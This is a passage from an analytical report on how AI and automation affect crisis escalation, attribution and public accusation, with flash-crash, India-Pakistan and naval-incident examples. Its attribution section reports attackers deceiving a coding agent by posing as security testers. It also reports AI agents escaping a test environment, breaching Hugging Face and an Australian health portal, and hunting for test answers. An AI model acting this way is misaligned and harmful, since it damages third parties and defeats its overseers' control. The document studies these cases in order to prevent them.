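A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored price and time. An earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about twenty minutes. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports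 that they traded 27,000 contracts in fourteen seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold more.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's safeguard halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers then returned, and prices stabilised and rose. The pause did not correct the program, which kept selling into the rising market for about six more minutes, but it gave other traders a moment to notice that prices were too low.

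*The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and that they traded as they had on the three previous days. This contradicts the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, which calls high-frequency algorithms the primary drivers of the crash. The study's finding makes the military comparison more worrying because it suggests that machines can contribute to a crisis while behaving as they do on a quiet day, so testing each system separately might not reveal the danger.

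American exchanges now use circuit breakers, rules that stop trading automatically after a sharp price move. IFLR's *PRIMER* lists the market-wide triggers as falls in the S&P 500 of 7, 13 and 20 per cent from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3.25 p.m. stops trading for fifteen minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. After the 2010 crash, regulators added breakers for single shares. The first version halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the preceding five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, describes a later version that prevents trades outside a price band around the recent average.

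The length of a pause has to suit the people who will use it. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second halt had worked well on 6 May but might be too short if major news were moving the market. Five seconds let traders correct an obviously wrong price, but a government would need longer than that just to reach its own officials.

Circuit breakers work because an exchange can impose them on every trader, whatever they would prefer. Brown and his colleagues point out that combat has no such central control. Johnson makes the same point about international relations, where no authority stands above states to enforce fail-safe rules. Markets also recover more easily, since a share price can return to its old level within minutes but the deaths of the three people on State B's launch cannot be reversed.

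As a substitute, Brown and his colleagues propose that governments agree on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain a breaker tied to the metric. If the fighting grew too fast, the breakers would pause or reduce offensive action on all sides but leave surveillance running so that commanders could still see what was happening. They concede that an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying under the trigger, so they suggest measures that register subtler aggression and rules that let defenders respond in proportion. They accept some short-term defeats to avoid a wider war.

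They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as evidence that states can cooperate in this way. But its inspectors look for chemicals and factories, whereas a state could remove a breaker from its software in an afternoon without a rival noticing, and the losing side would have a strong reason to do so. A more realistic option is for a state to limit its own systems, as the two-defence model suggests, and accept the disadvantage.

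### India and Pakistan in 2025

The India-Pakistan crisis of April and May 2025 shows how fast a confrontation between nuclear powers can move. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack, and Pakistan denied it. The table is based on McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026) and the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary. Times are in Indian Standard Time.

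| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | India suspends a river-sharing treaty, closes a border crossing and expels diplomats | One day after the attack |
| 24 April | Pakistan closes its airspace to Indian aircraft, halts trade and expels diplomats | One day |
| 7 May, about 1 am | India strikes nine sites; Pakistan apparently shoots down several Indian aircraft within hours | Thirteen days |
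| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan sends drones against India, by India's account | Most of a day |
| Morning of 8 May | India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars with drones | Hours |
| Night of 8–9 May | Both sides send more drones | Most of a day |
| Night of 9–10 May | India strikes about eleven military sites; both sides use missiles | About a day, then minutes or hours |
| 10 May, 3.30 pm | The two armies' operations chiefs agree on a ceasefire from 5 pm | About half a day |

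India took fifteen days to strike. It had advanced systems for finding targets, but they did not speed up the government's decision. Once the strikes began, the exchange lasted just under 88 hours. On the last night the steps came so close together that, in Clary's judgement, neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was".

CSIS's *What Led to the Recent Crisis Between India and Pakistan?* recounts two weeks of clashes and of diplomatic and military measures before India's strikes on Pakistan. Clary says that observers assumed India would respond and were already debating the form and scale of the response. The delay did not prevent the strikes, but it may have helped India plan a limited attack on sites that it linked to terrorism, away from Pakistani military targets. One crisis is not enough evidence that a quicker attack would have been broader.

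The daylight hours of 7 May were comparatively quiet, and Clary thinks the fighting could have ended there. India had struck its targets, and Pakistan had shown that it could inflict losses on India. India says it used the military hotline that day to tell Pakistan it would stop if Pakistan did not escalate. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that their success in the air was not enough to deter India in future.

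The events that followed show why the two-defence model's single measure of intensity is unrealistic. India called its drone attack on the morning of 8 May a reply in the same domain and at the same intensity. But Pakistan publicly denied having sent any drones the night before, so its public saw a new act of aggression. Even Pakistanis who believed India may have thought that attacks on Karachi and Lahore, their two largest cities, were out of proportion to drones over smaller Indian towns. The number of locations attacked is no better a measure. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* records that Pakistan attacked 15 locations on the first night and 36 in the next round, yet most of the evidence indicates that the drones did little damage either time.

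The crisis still moved slowly enough for outsiders to intervene. On the evening of 9 May, Vice President JD Vance telephoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. India struck the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad about five hours later, so the call did not prevent the worst night. By about eight the next morning in Pakistan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spoken to the country's army chief, and the ceasefire followed that afternoon. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* lists decisions taken over hours rather than seconds among the things earlier crisis management relied on. Confusion persisted even with those hours, and fabricated recordings of officials made it worse. Clary infers that Pakistan agreed to pursue a ceasefire before it could have assessed most of the damage its own missiles had done.

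### Ways to slow an incident

An approval point requires a person's approval before the next step. If the two defences in the model needed approval after two rounds, they would wait at an intensity of 2.4. The usefulness of this check depends on how long the person has and whether they can doubt the machine. Afzal reports that Indian officials put the accuracy of their targeting system at about 94 per cent. At that rate, about 12 of 200 proposed targets would be wrong. An officer who spent thirty seconds on each target would need 100 minutes to review them all and might still miss the errors. SIPRI notes that time pressure can prevent even people who fully understand a system from checking its output thoroughly.

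Caps on automatic responses also work when no one is monitoring the system. A navy could allow an autonomous boat one warning manoeuvre and then require it to stop, or an air-defence battery could have a fixed number of shots before it must ask permission to fire again. In the model, a cap of 2 on each response keeps the intensity at 2 or below for any number of rounds. But commanders cannot foresee every encounter, and CNAS warns that an autonomous system will follow its rule even after the rule has stopped making sense. A human crew can interpret a broad instruction to defend a claim without starting a war, but CNAS wrote in 2021 that no AI system could. Current language models handle loosely worded instructions much better, but a patrol boat's steering software need not contain one.

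Geographic limits confine automatic action, or a whole conflict, to a defined area. In May 2025 Indian and Pakistani ground forces fired on each other only in and around Kashmir, and Clary found no evidence that any crewed aircraft entered the other side's airspace. The navies manoeuvred but did not fight. But missiles and drones easily crossed these limits, and two of India's first nine targets were deeper in Pakistani Punjab than any Indian attack since the 1971 war. A limit drawn on a map would help little in the patrol-boat case, because both states would include the same waters in their limits. State A could instead program its boats to stop anywhere they came within 500 metres of a vessel that might have a crew.

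Governments can also wait for evidence before responding. In April 2025 Pakistan's prime minister said he was open to a neutral investigation of the Pahalgam attack, but India rejected the idea. Some former Indian officials told McClafferty that their distrust came from the 2008 Mumbai attack, after which India handed over evidence and, in its view, saw no meaningful action. Waiting is useful only if both sides expect the evidence to change what happens next. State A could give State B a reason to wait by promising to hand over the boat's steering logs by a fixed hour, since a promise without a deadline might look like an attempt to avoid blame.

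Pauses between steps give each side time to see what the other has done and decide whether to stop. Afzal proposes "decision buffers" for South Asia, mechanisms that would slow action at critical moments, but does not say how they would work or who would trigger them. The quiet day of 7 May was an unplanned buffer, and it failed because only one side was satisfied with the results so far. A pause is more likely to hold if each government can tell its public that it has already responded, which Clary suggests may partly explain why Pakistan was ready to stop on 10 May.

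### The case against delay

India's restraint may have contributed to its aircraft losses, though it was at most one cause. On 7 May 2025 its air force attacked only sites linked to militants and left Pakistan's air defences alone. A wider attack on those defences would have killed soldiers and looked like the start of a war, but it might have protected the Indian pilots. Clary, who thinks Pakistan probably shot down several planes, suggests that political and military logic may have conflicted. At the end of May General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, acknowledged that India had lost aircraft but did not say how many.

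Delay can also give the other side the initiative. Pakistan used the two weeks before the strikes to reduce the number of people in buildings that India might attack. On 8 and 9 May, while Pakistan was probing India's defences with drones, India was destroying radars, which probably made its large attack on 10 May easier. A state that fears a disarming strike has the most to lose by waiting. According to Johnson, China worries that its early-warning systems would miss an American first strike, so it has prioritised avoiding missed attacks. Such a choice usually leads to more false alarms.

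Leaders also answer to people who want a response. On 8 May some in Pakistan's elite complained privately that their government should have hit back the night before, because waiting had invited another attack. The next day Pakistan's military spokesman said that India would get an answer "in our own timing", which presented the delay as a choice. After the strike on Nur Khan, Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that it had left Pakistan with "no option but to retaliate". Pakistan did have other options, and it took one of them that afternoon. But a leader who believes that the public will not tolerate a pause has very little time to decide, however fast or slow the machines are.

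The risk of waiting for an explanation depends on whether another launch could be hit. If State A's boat is alone and has stopped, State B risks almost nothing by waiting forty minutes. If six more boats are approaching, each minute of waiting endangers other crews, and State B may lose another launch before it has proof. State B could then pull its launches out of reach for the night. This would protect the crews and give both governments time to learn what happened, but it would also leave the disputed waters to State A until morning.

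## Attribution: finding out who acted and why

State B can hardly choose a response to the ramming without some idea of who caused it. Attribution means establishing which machine, operator, organisation and state were behind an act, and whether anyone intended it. These five questions each need their own evidence. The table shows how much State B might have established about each after forty minutes.

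| Question | Usual evidence | State B's answer after forty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine acted? | Wreckage, radar tracks, video, network addresses | An uncrewed boat of a type that only State A uses in these waters |
| Which operator was running it? | Control signals, login records, duty rosters | Unknown, because the boat was steering itself |
| Which organisation did the operator work for? | Ownership, contracts, payments | Probably State A's navy, unless an intruder had taken control |
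| On whose authority did it act? | Orders, standing instructions, software settings | Unknown |
| What was the intention? | Motive, earlier and later conduct, recorded decisions | Unknown |

State B may correctly identify the boat and the navy that owns it but still be wrong about whether State A's government intended to kill anyone.

### How investigators narrow the answer

Most methods of attribution come from computer networks, where investigators learn little even from the machine used in an attack, because an intruder may work through rented or hijacked servers in several countries without their owners' knowledge. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) describes attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels, and rejects the common view that it is a technical problem which forensic evidence either solves or fails to solve. On the tactical level, technicians study how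 the intruder got in and what the code did. On the operational level, analysts combine these findings with other intelligence to build a profile of the attacker. On the strategic level, officials ask who was responsible, why, and how much is at stake politically.

Technical work can often identify the machine and sometimes the operator. Finding out who authorised the act and what they intended usually takes other evidence, such as an intercepted order or a source inside the organisation. Rid and Buchanan also say that good attribution needs time and stress-testing of its conclusions, and there is little opportunity for either during a crisis at sea.

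Investigators usually start with a suspect in mind. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, proposes making this suspicion explicit by asking, before analysts examine an attack, which states have both the capacity and the incentive to delegate such attacks to non-state hackers. This is meant to reduce false accusations, which can make governments more hostile and therefore quicker to accuse each other again. One weakness of the method is that a third party trying to start a quarrel would imitate the most likely suspect. Digital records are easy to copy, alter or invent, and an attacker can also disguise an attack as an accident or as incompetence.

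AI weakens some of the clues investigators use to identify an attacker. They have often taken a large and skilful operation as a sign of a state, because few others could assemble enough experts. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that AI agents will ease this shortage of experts. If he is right, skill will be weaker evidence of a state. Working hours and spelling mistakes, which can help identify a human team, also reveal less when software does most of the work.

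The larger change is that AI can make intent harder to establish. When a person breaks into a network or fires a gun, investigators can look for whoever made the decision at that moment. When an AI system acts without a human in the loop, there may be no such person, only earlier decisions about the system's training and limits, so an accidental attack and an ordered one can leave the same evidence.

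### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a handful of cases. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators had tricked it by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences.

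Although an AI did most of the work, the attackers' intention was fairly easy to establish because people chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to break-in, and decided which data to take. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The person's instructions in those minutes are the best evidence of intent. They went to Anthropic's own model, so the company could study the attackers' side of the operation, which a victim examining its own network could not have done.

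The link to the Chinese state is harder to assess. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in it but did not disclose how it had identified the group, as a New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out. The attackers also relied mostly on freely available tools, whereas investigators often recognise a group by its custom software. Anthropic may well have good evidence, such as account details, but outsiders cannot check it. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded the next day. According to the ministry's published transcript, he said he was not familiar with the specifics, dismissed accusations made without evidence, and said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law.

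### Breaches that nobody ordered

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the models had escaped from a closed test environment and gone looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

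Although the companies were cooperating, their first accounts gave materially different routes into the systems. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done. When Hugging Face investigated, it tried to analyse the records with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data, so it used a model it could run on its own machines.

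An earlier breach took far longer to emerge. On 19 June an OpenAI agent, whose task was to research medical spending, got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released to parliament:

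| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
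| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

In both cases the answer came from the operator's admission. Outsiders could have found part of it without that admission. Transluce, an independent research lab, examined public traces of attempts by AI agents to hack three more websites. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that the lab directly linked two of the three to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. Older, cruder traces involved some of the same targets, but Transluce was less confident that the same agents had left them. It also warned that the public records were incomplete.

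Australia is an American ally, so the breach led to a complaint rather than a security crisis. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable, and his government protested to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Tribune's *In world's 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that "our models took actions we did not intend". If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing might have found it and spent weeks assuming an American intelligence agency had sent it. The same statement from OpenAI, 83 days later, would then have looked like a cover story.

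In November Albanese announced that Australia would require AI companies to report such incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a reporting law. The rule should shorten delays among friendly countries, but a company that works closely with a rival's armed forces may not be free to comply.

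### Records that could tell a fault from an order

State A could best answer State B's questions with records from the boat itself, kept in a tamper-evident log, where any later change can be detected. Each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering one entry makes every later code wrong. If the boat sends its latest code to a neutral body every minute, State A cannot rewrite the log afterwards without creating a mismatch with the codes that body holds. The log could show what the sensors detected, how the software classified the launch, and which commands the boat received. It would not prove that the sensor data was accurate, and it would not include an order that an admiral gave by telephone.

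Recording orders would fill part of this gap. If State A's navy stores every instruction to the boat's supervisors and every change to its settings, investigators can check whether anyone asked for a close approach. The absence of such a request is persuasive only if officers cannot easily give orders that go unrecorded.

Model identifiers show which version of the software was running. Investigators could then feed the sensor data recorded in the log into the same version and watch what it does. If it steers into the launch in most of a thousand repetitions, the collision did not require a last-minute command. It could still have been intentional, because State A could have trained its boats to crowd or ram foreign vessels. The software would then ram the launch in the replays even though nobody gave an order that night. The instructions to the developers and the results of earlier tests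 would be better evidence of intention than the boat's log.

AI agents on networks could carry an identifier that also names their developer. With one, Hugging Face might have known at once whose agent it was facing. Identifiers would help mainly with accidents, since a spy would remove the identifier or forge somebody else's.

Governments have good reasons to withhold all these records. The boat's log would reveal how well its sensors work at night and which situations its software handles badly, and an enemy could exploit both. Proof of another state's act may expose the informant or the intercepted line that supplied it. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's national time centre with 42 types of cyber weapon. The ministry said it had evidence but did not include it in its post (Fortune, 2025). After the United States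 blamed North Korea for the 2014 cyberattack on Sony, experts remained sceptical until the FBI supplied more evidence. State A also has reason to stay silent because an accurate log might prove that it was careless.

China often answers accusations by pointing to the lack of published proof. It did so again in November 2026, after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that China would "highly likely" use AI routinely in hacking by 2028. Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called for new rules at the United Nations. The objection is weak against a forecast, which nobody can prove in advance, but stronger against a claim about a past act, such as Anthropic's.

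State A could offer some proof without making its log public. It could show the log to a neutral inspector. It could also release only the final hash on the first night, which would reveal nothing about the sensors but would stop anyone from rewriting the log undetected before an inspector arrived. State B faces a similar choice about its own evidence when it decides whether to name State A in public.

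### What counts as a state's act in law

International law settles some of these questions without any finding about intention. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Lawyers generally regard them as customary law, which binds all states. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, including its armed forces and ministries, even when officials acting in their official capacity exceed their authority or disobey orders. It is also responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control, even if they hold no office.

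Because a machine is neither a state organ nor a person, attribution ordinarily depends on who deployed it. If State A's navy sent the boat out, the ramming is State A's act whether the software failed or a junior officer gave an unauthorised command. If a private gang seized the controls, the ramming is not State A's act, although State B could still complain that State A protected the boat badly.

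The hardest disputes concern state control over private groups. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and equipped, because it lacked effective control over the operations in which the abuses occurred. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later proposed a looser test for organised armed groups, but the court kept its own test in 2007. Anthropic's phrase "state-sponsored" could describe a relationship that meets the court's standard or one that falls well short of it.

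American agencies used weaker wording in September 2026, when they accused four Chinese AI companies of extracting the capabilities of American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to an Associated Press report in WSVN's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Awareness alone would not make the companies' conduct an act of the Chinese state. By the same rules, the breaches by OpenAI's agents were not acts of the United States, since there is no sign that American officials directed them. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare breach broke no current Australian law, and that the government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such acts.

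An act can be attributed to a state without being unlawful. This matters most when an AI system uses force because it has mistaken something harmless for an attack. Suppose that State A's boat had been armed and fired on the launch after classifying it as an attacker. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, State A has broken the law, however careful it was, because no attack occurred. On a more lenient reading, State A is excused if its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable given what it knew at the time. The United States suggested something similar after one of its warships shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and several other governments seemed to agree. Lawyers have written very little about how either reading applies to errors by AI.

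Under the lenient reading, State A would have to show that it took reasonable care before deploying the boat, including training the software on enough good data and testing it in realistic conditions. A stricter standard, sometimes called "abundance of caution", would also require very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break in, and trials against the kinds of machines it might meet. The burden of proof should fall on State A, because only State A has the test records. If State B had secretly corrupted the training data, much of the blame could shift to State B, unless State A would have caught the corruption with proper security and testing.

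State A might instead plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond a state's control that makes it impossible to meet an obligation. The plea fails if the state contributed to the situation or accepted the risk. For example, two navies' uncrewed submarines might meet for the first time. One uses sonar to inspect the other, which jams the sonar. The first then fires a warning shot, and the second fires missiles back. Each followed its programming, and neither navy wanted a fight. A decade ago both governments could have called the exchange unforeseeable, but so many navies now use these vehicles that they should expect such encounters and test for them.

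Agreeing on these standards before an incident would give State B some assurance that it would be compensated even without proof of intent, and so slightly less reason to retaliate. Its leaders would still want to know whether the ramming was deliberate.

### How much suspicion justifies retaliation

Suppose that State B's analysts, before they examine any evidence from that night, put the chance of a deliberate ramming at 20 per cent. Radar then shows that the boat turned towards the launch just before the impact. The analysts think such a turn 90 per cent likely if someone ordered the ramming and 30 per cent likely if nobody did, since faulty software might also turn the wrong way. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new suspicion of:

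(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The turn has more than doubled the suspicion, to about 43 per cent, but the ramming is still more likely to have been unintended.

Whether a 43 per cent probability that the ramming was deliberate justifies retaliation depends on the harm each possible mistake would do. Let p be this probability, W the harm of retaliating wrongly and N the harm of leaving a real attack unanswered. The expected harm is (1 − p) × W for retaliation and p × N for restraint, so retaliation is better only when p exceeds W ÷ (W + N). If W = 3 and N = 5, this threshold is 37.5 per cent, and State B should retaliate. If W = 3 and N = 2, it is 60 per cent, and State B should hold back. Two ministers who agree on every fact about the boat may therefore disagree about the response because one worries more about inviting another attack.

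| Suspicion before the evidence | Suspicion after the turn | Retaliate if N = 5? | Retaliate if N = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | No | No |
| 20% | 43% | Yes | No |
| 40% | 67% | Yes | Yes |

The starting figure also matters a great deal. A government that has distrusted its neighbour for decades may start at 40 per cent, and the same radar track then justifies retaliation whichever of the two costs it assumes.

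Analysts can easily misuse the method. If a survivor also reports the turn, he is describing the event that the radar recorded, and counting his report as independent evidence would wrongly raise the suspicion to 69 per cent. The figure of 30 per cent is a guess about another state's software, and State B has few ways to check it. If faulty boats of this type turned towards nearby vessels as often as boats under orders did, the turn would not be evidence either way, and the suspicion would stay at 20 per cent.

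The calculation also omits some of State B's options, such as protesting or waiting for more evidence. It does not account for a risk that State A deliberately accepted, like the one in Schelling's rocking boat. W and N are political judgements, and a leader who has already decided to retaliate can choose values that justify it.

The same arithmetic shows how much a trustworthy log would reduce suspicion. Suppose State A hands over a log containing no command to ram, and the analysts would expect one like it after 90 per cent of unintended collisions. If State A could easily have forged it, they might also expect one after half of all deliberate rammings. Their suspicion that the collision was deliberate then falls from 43 to 29 per cent, just low enough to rule out retaliation at either cost. If the log is tamper-evident, and only 10 per cent of deliberate rammings would produce a clean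 one, the suspicion falls to about 8 per cent. State A has to deliver the log before State B's leaders decide, which it can do only if the boat survived the collision or sent its records ashore beforehand.

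## Deciding when to name the responsible state publicly

Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named actor was responsible for an incident. The decision to make one is separate from the investigation, because a government can know who caused an incident and say nothing, or accuse a rival before it knows much. State B has to decide while its suspicions are still changing, and an accusation will affect what people in both countries expect their leaders to do next.

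### The options

State B can stay silent, complain to State A in private, issue a statement with allies, publicly blame State A without allies, or publish evidence along with the blame. The table compares how these choices affect the pressure on State B to retaliate, State A's room to back down, and State B's intelligence sources.

| Option | Pressure on State B to retaliate | State A's room to retreat | State B's sources |
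|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Low, unless the story leaks | Wide: it can change its conduct and admit nothing | Safe |
| Private message | Low, though officials who know may want action | Wide: it can apologise or stop patrols quietly | State A learns some of what State B knows |
| Joint statement | Moderate: allies may urge restraint or expect firmness | Narrower: it must answer several governments | Allies will want to see the evidence |
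| Public blame | High: voters expect something to follow | Narrow, but it can still demand proof | Mostly safe |
| Blame with evidence | Depends on what the evidence shows | Denial becomes hard, but an apology is still possible | Most exposed |

A radar track of the boat turning towards the launch would anger State B's public, while proof of a steering fault would give its leaders a reason to wait. Coastguard radar is not secret, but publishing a recording of State A's naval radio would show State A which channels State B can hear. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency", in which a government justifies its accusation but may withhold some information for strategic reasons.

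### Egloff and Smeets's framework

In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2021) advise governments to decide before an attack happens what they want from an accusation, so that the attacker does not push them into a hasty response. A government may want to set a rule for acceptable conduct, deter the attacker, or force it to rebuild its tools. It may also want to warn other potential victims, draw allies together, or win credit for its own intelligence agencies.

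Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that public disclosures did not deter the groups but did make them pause. If navies behave similarly, naming State A might keep its boats in port for a while without changing its claim to the waters.

The framework then asks what makes an accusation easier or harder:

- **Intelligence.** The evidence may be uncertain, or an accusation may expose its source. Somebody else may also publish the story first.
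- **Severity.** Other governments may not care about a minor incident. An accusation of spying also sets no useful rule if the accuser spies too.
- **Political situation.** In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military hackers during preparations for a presidential summit, which pushed cybersecurity up the agenda. A rival that has already received private complaints may interpret a public one as escalation.
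- **What follows.** An accusation can open the way to sanctions or a United Nations debate, but the accused state may respond too. Repeated silence can make an act seem acceptable.

The Netherlands had favourable answers to most of these questions in 2018. On 13 April Dutch officers caught four members of Russian military intelligence in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The men had equipment for breaking into its network. The Dutch expelled them but did not announce the case until 4 October. Nothing leaked in the meantime, which gave the Dutch time to work with Britain and the United States on a diplomatic campaign. Within a day of the announcement, seventeen other states and two international organisations had backed them. The Dutch published the men's passports and a receipt for their taxi from the barracks to Moscow airport.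 They lost little or no intelligence by doing so because they had caught the men in person.

Incidents involving AI will rarely give a government as much time or evidence as the Dutch had. The Russian operation failed and hurt nobody, so the Dutch could wait almost six months without facing public anger. Finding four officers with hacking equipment also left little doubt about intent, whereas an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to arrest. The framework does not weight its considerations, so two governments could apply it to the same facts and choose differently. Egloff and Smeets acknowledge that there is still little research on how well different forms of disclosure work.

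### Why rivals sometimes keep each other's secrets

During the Korean War the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to take part in the air war against American-led forces. American intelligence soon detected them, but Washington kept the secret until it declassified the relevant documents about half a century later, according to a review of Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) in Lawfare.

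In *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals hide each other's involvement because both fear a wider war. In *Austin Carson*, an E-International Relations interview about the book, he says limited war is hard to achieve because leaders may face demands for revenge at home and each side may misjudge how far the other intends to go. Secrecy helps with both problems. Americans who did not know about the Soviet pilots could not demand retaliation against them, and Shulsky (2019), reviewing the book, notes that secrecy avoids stirring up opinion in the rival state too. Moscow's efforts to hide the pilots also showed Washington that Moscow wanted to keep the war limited.

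Carson extends the argument to open secrets, which are widely known but no government involved will confirm. The press reported widely on American involvement in Afghanistan under President Reagan, for example. He thinks official silence still helps limit escalation in such cases, though less than real secrecy does.

H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) contains three reviews of Carson's book and his reply. John Schuessler, one of the reviewers, reports that Carson's theory explains 12 of the book's 16 interventions, which come from the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. But he suspects that states keep interventions secret only in wars they can accept losing, and he would not expect the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks argues that democratic leaders risk looking passive if the secret holds and deceitful if it leaks. Carson replies that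 leaders can reassure hawkish legislators in closed briefings, although every briefing adds people who could leak the secret.

### Keeping quiet about a machine

A government that has lost only a drone can more easily practice Carson's kind of restraint and leave the loss unmentioned, because it has no dead crew to account for and no captured pilot to recover. Such restraint is also easier after an intrusion by an AI agent, which leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph.

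However, he also argues that governments are more likely to hide a rival's involvement when nobody else is exposing it, and today many more people might. A private company may be the first to know, as with Anthropic, which itself named China as the sponsor of the 2025 espionage campaign. Egloff and Smeets observe that security companies often respect a victim's wish for secrecy but that the media do not.

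A strike in the 2026 war with Iran shows that outsiders can gather evidence of who was responsible before the state admits it. On 28 February two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Within two weeks The New York Times (2026) had assembled satellite images, social media posts and verified videos that pointed to the United States, while administration officials declined to comment. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By late September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

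Governments can also restrict what outsiders see. In April the satellite company Planet Labs said it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone because the US government had asked all imagery providers to do so (Shakil, Reuters, 2026). TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) describes satellite imagery as one of the few widely available tools news organisations have to verify strikes. The request came too late to block satellite images of Minab, and it could not have stopped an Iranian news agency from publishing its video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base beside the school.

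Iran wanted the world to know about the Minab strike, so that case does not test whether two rivals would hide an incident together. It does show that official silence can continue for months after an incident is exposed, as Carson's account of open secrets would suggest. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship is a closer fit for his argument, since both governments said little about it.

### "The machine did it"

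State A could admit that the boat was its own but blame the software. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines a Russian air-defence battery shooting down a Turkish jet, after which Russia says the autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned. Turkey asks its ally the United States for military action. Leys suggests that Washington could use the doubt to propose inspections instead, arguing that retaliation has no target if no one is to blame.

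Blaming a malfunction only works if the malfunction is plausible. Autonomy makes it more plausible, because a navy can hardly blame a malfunction when a human captain steers into another vessel on a clear course. Collisions in US Navy tests show that drone boats sometimes behave in ways nobody intended.

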